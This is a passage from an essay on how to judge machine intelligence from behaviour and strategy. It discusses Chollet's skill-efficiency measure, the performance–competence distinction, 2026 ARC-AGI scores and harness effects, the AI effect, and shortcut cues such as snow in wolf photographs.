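The argument works against defining intelligence by behaviour, but it is much weaker against using behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because real systems have limited storage. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and would fit on a phone. For numbers of up to ten digits, the table would need 10<sup>20</sup> entries, too many for any existing model to store. A system that reliably adds random ten-digit numbers is therefore not looking up whole sums, although it may still combine many narrow rules. Testing a system on a wide enough range of inputs can rule out some unintelligent methods even if nobody examines the network's internals.

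### How much practice the skill took

The software engineer François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, moves the question from the skill to how a system acquired it. Developers can obtain almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In much simplified form, his measure is the average over many tasks of

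generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

where *priors* are the relevant knowledge a system starts with and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the test situations differ from what it has practised.

Suppose two systems reach the same level in an unfamiliar game. In arbitrary units, the game's difficulty is 20 and both systems have priors of 10, but one needed 10 units of experience and the other 990. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 20/20 = 1 for the first system and 20/1,000 = 0.02 for the second. Both could have ended up with the same strategy, and an analysis of the finished systems might find no difference between them. The definition also explains what is wrong with Block's machine. Its programmers supplied every reply in advance, so its priors are enormous and it never meets a situation they did not prepare for.

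In *Breakout*, relevance on the tunnel began to rise only after four or five million updates. A person who found the tunnel in their second game would be using much the same strategy after far less practice, but would also have started with knowledge the network lacked. Lapuschkin and colleagues point to research on the basic ideas of objects and physics that even infants have. A fair comparison would have to count this knowledge as priors, and nobody knows exactly how to measure it. Measuring the experience of a language model trained on a vast amount of text is no easier.

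A system that learns quickly can still learn a shortcut. A classifier might need only five horse pictures to learn to rely on the copyright tag. Chollet's measure would give it a low score if the test pictures had no tag, but someone has to decide to include such pictures, so the measure depends on the choice of test situations just as an ordinary score does.

### Failure without incompetence

The distinction between performance and competence, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965, is a reason to be cautious about good scores. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that bad scores call for the same caution, because poor performance can hide competence. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it for longer, which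 suggests that they expected it to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees and humans really differ in linguistic ability.

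Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with an example from image recognition:

| Change to the comparison | Earlier finding | Finding after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Give networks a model of the human retina | Tiny changes to a picture fool networks but not people | Changes that fool these networks can also fool people who see the picture briefly |
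| Let people choose only from a network's labels | Networks name familiar objects in pictures that look meaningless to people | People choose the network's label more often than chance |
| Let networks choose which pieces of a picture to use | People's accuracy drops sharply below a certain piece size, while networks' accuracy falls gradually | Networks show the same sharp drop |

One difference remained after this kind of scrutiny. Nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find easy. Neither blurry vision nor a restricted choice of labels could explain the result.

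Firestone also discusses the cat with elephant skin. Because networks learned to use shape when trained on repainted pictures, he concludes that they could have done so all along and that their usual training never required it. This goes a little too far, because retraining changes a network's weights. The result shows that the network's design can learn to use shape, but not how well the original trained network could have used it.

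In a footnote, he distinguishes whether a machine processes information as people do from whether it is truly intelligent. A fair comparison can correct a mistaken claim about a system's strategy or ability, but the second premise needs a separate argument.

### Competent strategies that people don't use

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. They observe that researchers who study these models almost always use it to question good performance, whereas psychologists who study people also use it to question poor performance. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions and describe several things that can hide it.

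A model's performance can depend on how researchers ask the question. A model may do badly when asked which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, yet assign the correct sentence a higher probability. Researchers may also give people and models unequal help. In one comparison using complicated nested sentences, people received instructions, practice and feedback and did better than the models, which received none of these. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

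A network's score also depends on how much computation it can use, just as a student may fail to solve a problem in their head but solve it on paper. One network that can repeat its internal steps before answering changed its preferred answer to a common-sense question from wrong to right as the number of repetitions grew. Competing processes inside a network can also lower its score. Millière and Rathkopf cite Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition, in which a network had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with it. The network's test results improved fully only when later training removed the memorised answers.

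An appeal to "ideal conditions" can excuse any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf propose that the cause of an excusable failure must lie outside the parts that produce success when things go well. This test is sensible but can be hard to apply, because it requires knowing something about the mechanism. In their own example, language models became worse at analogies between strings of letters when researchers rearranged the alphabet. Some researchers took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while others blamed the counting that the new version required. Whether counting is a separate obstacle or part of the reasoning depends on what someone means by analogy.

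Millière and Rathkopf also object to *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a strategy can't be competent if it differs from the human one. Competence depends instead on how general and flexible the strategy is. They contrast a table of memorised sums with a general algorithm that no person uses. Only the algorithm works for new sums, so a system that relies on the table isn't competent at addition, while one that uses the algorithm can be, even though its method is strange to us.

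The networks that add on a 113-hour clock are a good test of this view. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so a network could memorise the ones in its training data, but it would then have no answers for the rest. A network that uses the Clock method can answer those too, by adding angles, which isn't how people read a clock. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, it is competent at this kind of addition. Chollet would still want to know how much practice it needed and how it copes with other tasks. It couldn't hold a conversation with Turing's interrogator. These verdicts can all follow from the same, very well supported account of the network's strategy.

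Judging a strategy by its generality also raises the question of how general human strategies are. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against *anthropofabulation*, or judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability. The crowd workers tested by McCoy and colleagues got about a quarter of the HANS sentences wrong, so a model with the same score should not count as incompetent merely because it falls short of 100%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors, and correcting for one can easily lead to the other. The first is reading human traits into a model too easily, and the second is missing an ability because the model shows it in an unfamiliar way.

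### What the ARC-AGI scores leave open

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced the grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, which are meant to test how well a system copes with unfamiliar tasks. The newer ARC-AGI-3 places a system in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The table gives some scores from 2026.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
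| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, set-up with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published these results in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026), except for GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-1, which comes from OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

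When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March, the best score of any leading model was 0.50%, so models improved very quickly over about half a year. The low score in March did not reflect a permanent inability.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the test. Both scores date from the same day in September, so the difference doesn't come from a better model. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize uses its scores for comparisons. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's *context*, the text and other input available to it at each step.

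The two percentages alone can't explain this 37-point gap. If the features only keep earlier observations available, they may work like pen and paper, and the standard harness may have hidden an ability that the model already had. If they also select or summarise what matters, they perform part of the task, and the 99.9% is a score for the model and software together. Testing other models with the same features would help distinguish these cases, as would removing the features one at a time.

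They also don't show which strategy the model used. A system could solve an environment by working out its rules, by trying actions systematically, or by recognising a resemblance to something in its training. Each could lead to a high score, but they would count very differently under Chollet's definition, which also requires an estimate of prior practice. o3 produced some of its correct ConceptARC grids using unintended rules, which is a good reason to examine a newer model's strategies on a different test, though it doesn't show what those strategies are. OpenAI describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, while ARC Prize says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

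### When an explained strategy stops looking intelligent

One problem with measuring strategies is that people tend to stop regarding a machine as intelligent once they know how it does something, which is known as the *AI effect*. After the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics argued that it had relied on brute force and had no real understanding of chess. Turing noticed a similar reaction in 1950. He wrote that when someone claims a machine can never do a certain thing and then hears what kind of method it could use, they think the method "really rather base".

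Understanding a machine's strategy should not be enough to rule out intelligence. If it were, every successful measurement would count against the machine, whatever strategy it used, and the measurements would be irrelevant to the debate. People would also fail this standard as soon as neuroscientists could explain how they think.

A change of mind can be reasonable rather than prejudiced, though. Many people once assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to play excellent chess, and Deep Blue gave them a good reason to drop that assumption. An objection is worth taking seriously if it is about a particular defect. Block's complaint about the look-up machine is that someone else thought of every reply, and it would apply equally to a person who had memorised them. "It's just computation" applies to every computer program, so it can't be used to distinguish a good strategy from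 a bad one.

An explanation can also make a system look *more* capable. Researchers found evidence that the Sokoban network represents a route, and that it often follows a different one when they change that representation. This makes it harder to believe that the network merely reacts to the position on the screen.

### What the 2019 study concluded

Lapuschkin and colleagues discuss the AI effect in an appendix, just after stating that their classifier doesn't truly understand the concept of a horse. They acknowledge that relying on the tag is perfectly valid within the dataset, where tags do appear with horses, but argue that from a human point of view the classifier solves the problem without understanding it.

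Their edited pictures do support the narrower claim that the Fisher vector classifier had not learned to tell horses from things that accompany them. Saying that it didn't "understand" horses is a stronger claim, and the researchers don't give a criterion for understanding. The other classifier's heat maps don't show that it understood horses either, because they can't separate a horse's shape from the texture of its coat. Measuring a strategy is much more useful for disproving a particular claim of understanding than for establishing one.

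The researchers are more cautious about intelligence in general. They write that their work might "in the future enrich" the discussion of whether machines are truly intelligent. This is reasonable, since heat maps revealed differences that were not visible in the scores. They also suggest that explaining decisions could be a complement or a practical alternative to Turing's test. It can be a complement, but it is hard to see how it could be an alternative, because a heat map shows what contributed to a decision on one task and provides no standard for calling that decision intelligent.

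Lapuschkin and colleagues also say that the ability to explain is a crucial aspect of human behaviour, such as when a teacher shows a student how to solve a problem. But the researchers produced the explanations in the study, so the explanations are no evidence that the classifiers had this ability.

### Which judgements come from people

Automated analysis of strategies does not require a definition of intelligence. It can group similar decisions in collections too large for anyone to look through, and it can draw attention to cues that nobody expected, as SpRAy did with the padding around aeroplanes. It can also track how a strategy changes during training.

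People still have to decide what counts as one strategy. SpRAy put upright pictures with the tag and wide pictures with the tag into separate clusters. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier relies on tags would count these as one strategy, but an engineer who wants to crop the tags out may count two, because the tags are in different places.

People also decide which cues are legitimate, and this depends on what the task is for. Take an invented collection of 1,000 photographs:

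| | Snow in the picture | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 450 | 50 |
| Dog | 50 | 450 |

A classifier that answers "wolf" whenever there is snow gets 900 pictures right. Its heat maps highlight the snow, and clustering them would probably reveal the strategy quickly.

A farmer wants to use the classifier for an alarm that goes off when a wolf approaches the sheep. Here snow is a misleading cue, because the alarm would miss every wolf in summer and go off for every dog on a snowy day.

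An archivist wants the most likely label for each of several more photographs from the same collection, in which the animal is too blurred to identify. If these photographs follow the same pattern as the others, an animal in the snow has a 90% chance (450/500) of being a wolf. The snow is legitimate evidence for this purpose, and ignoring it would make the labels less accurate.

Running SpRAy on ten times as many pictures wouldn't show whether the strategy was a shortcut, because that depends on whether the farmer or the archivist will use it.

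Developers could automate part of this judgement with a program that raises a warning whenever much of the relevance falls on a cue from a forbidden list. But someone would have to put snow on the farmer's list and leave it off the archivist's, and each list would cover only the cues that people had already thought of.
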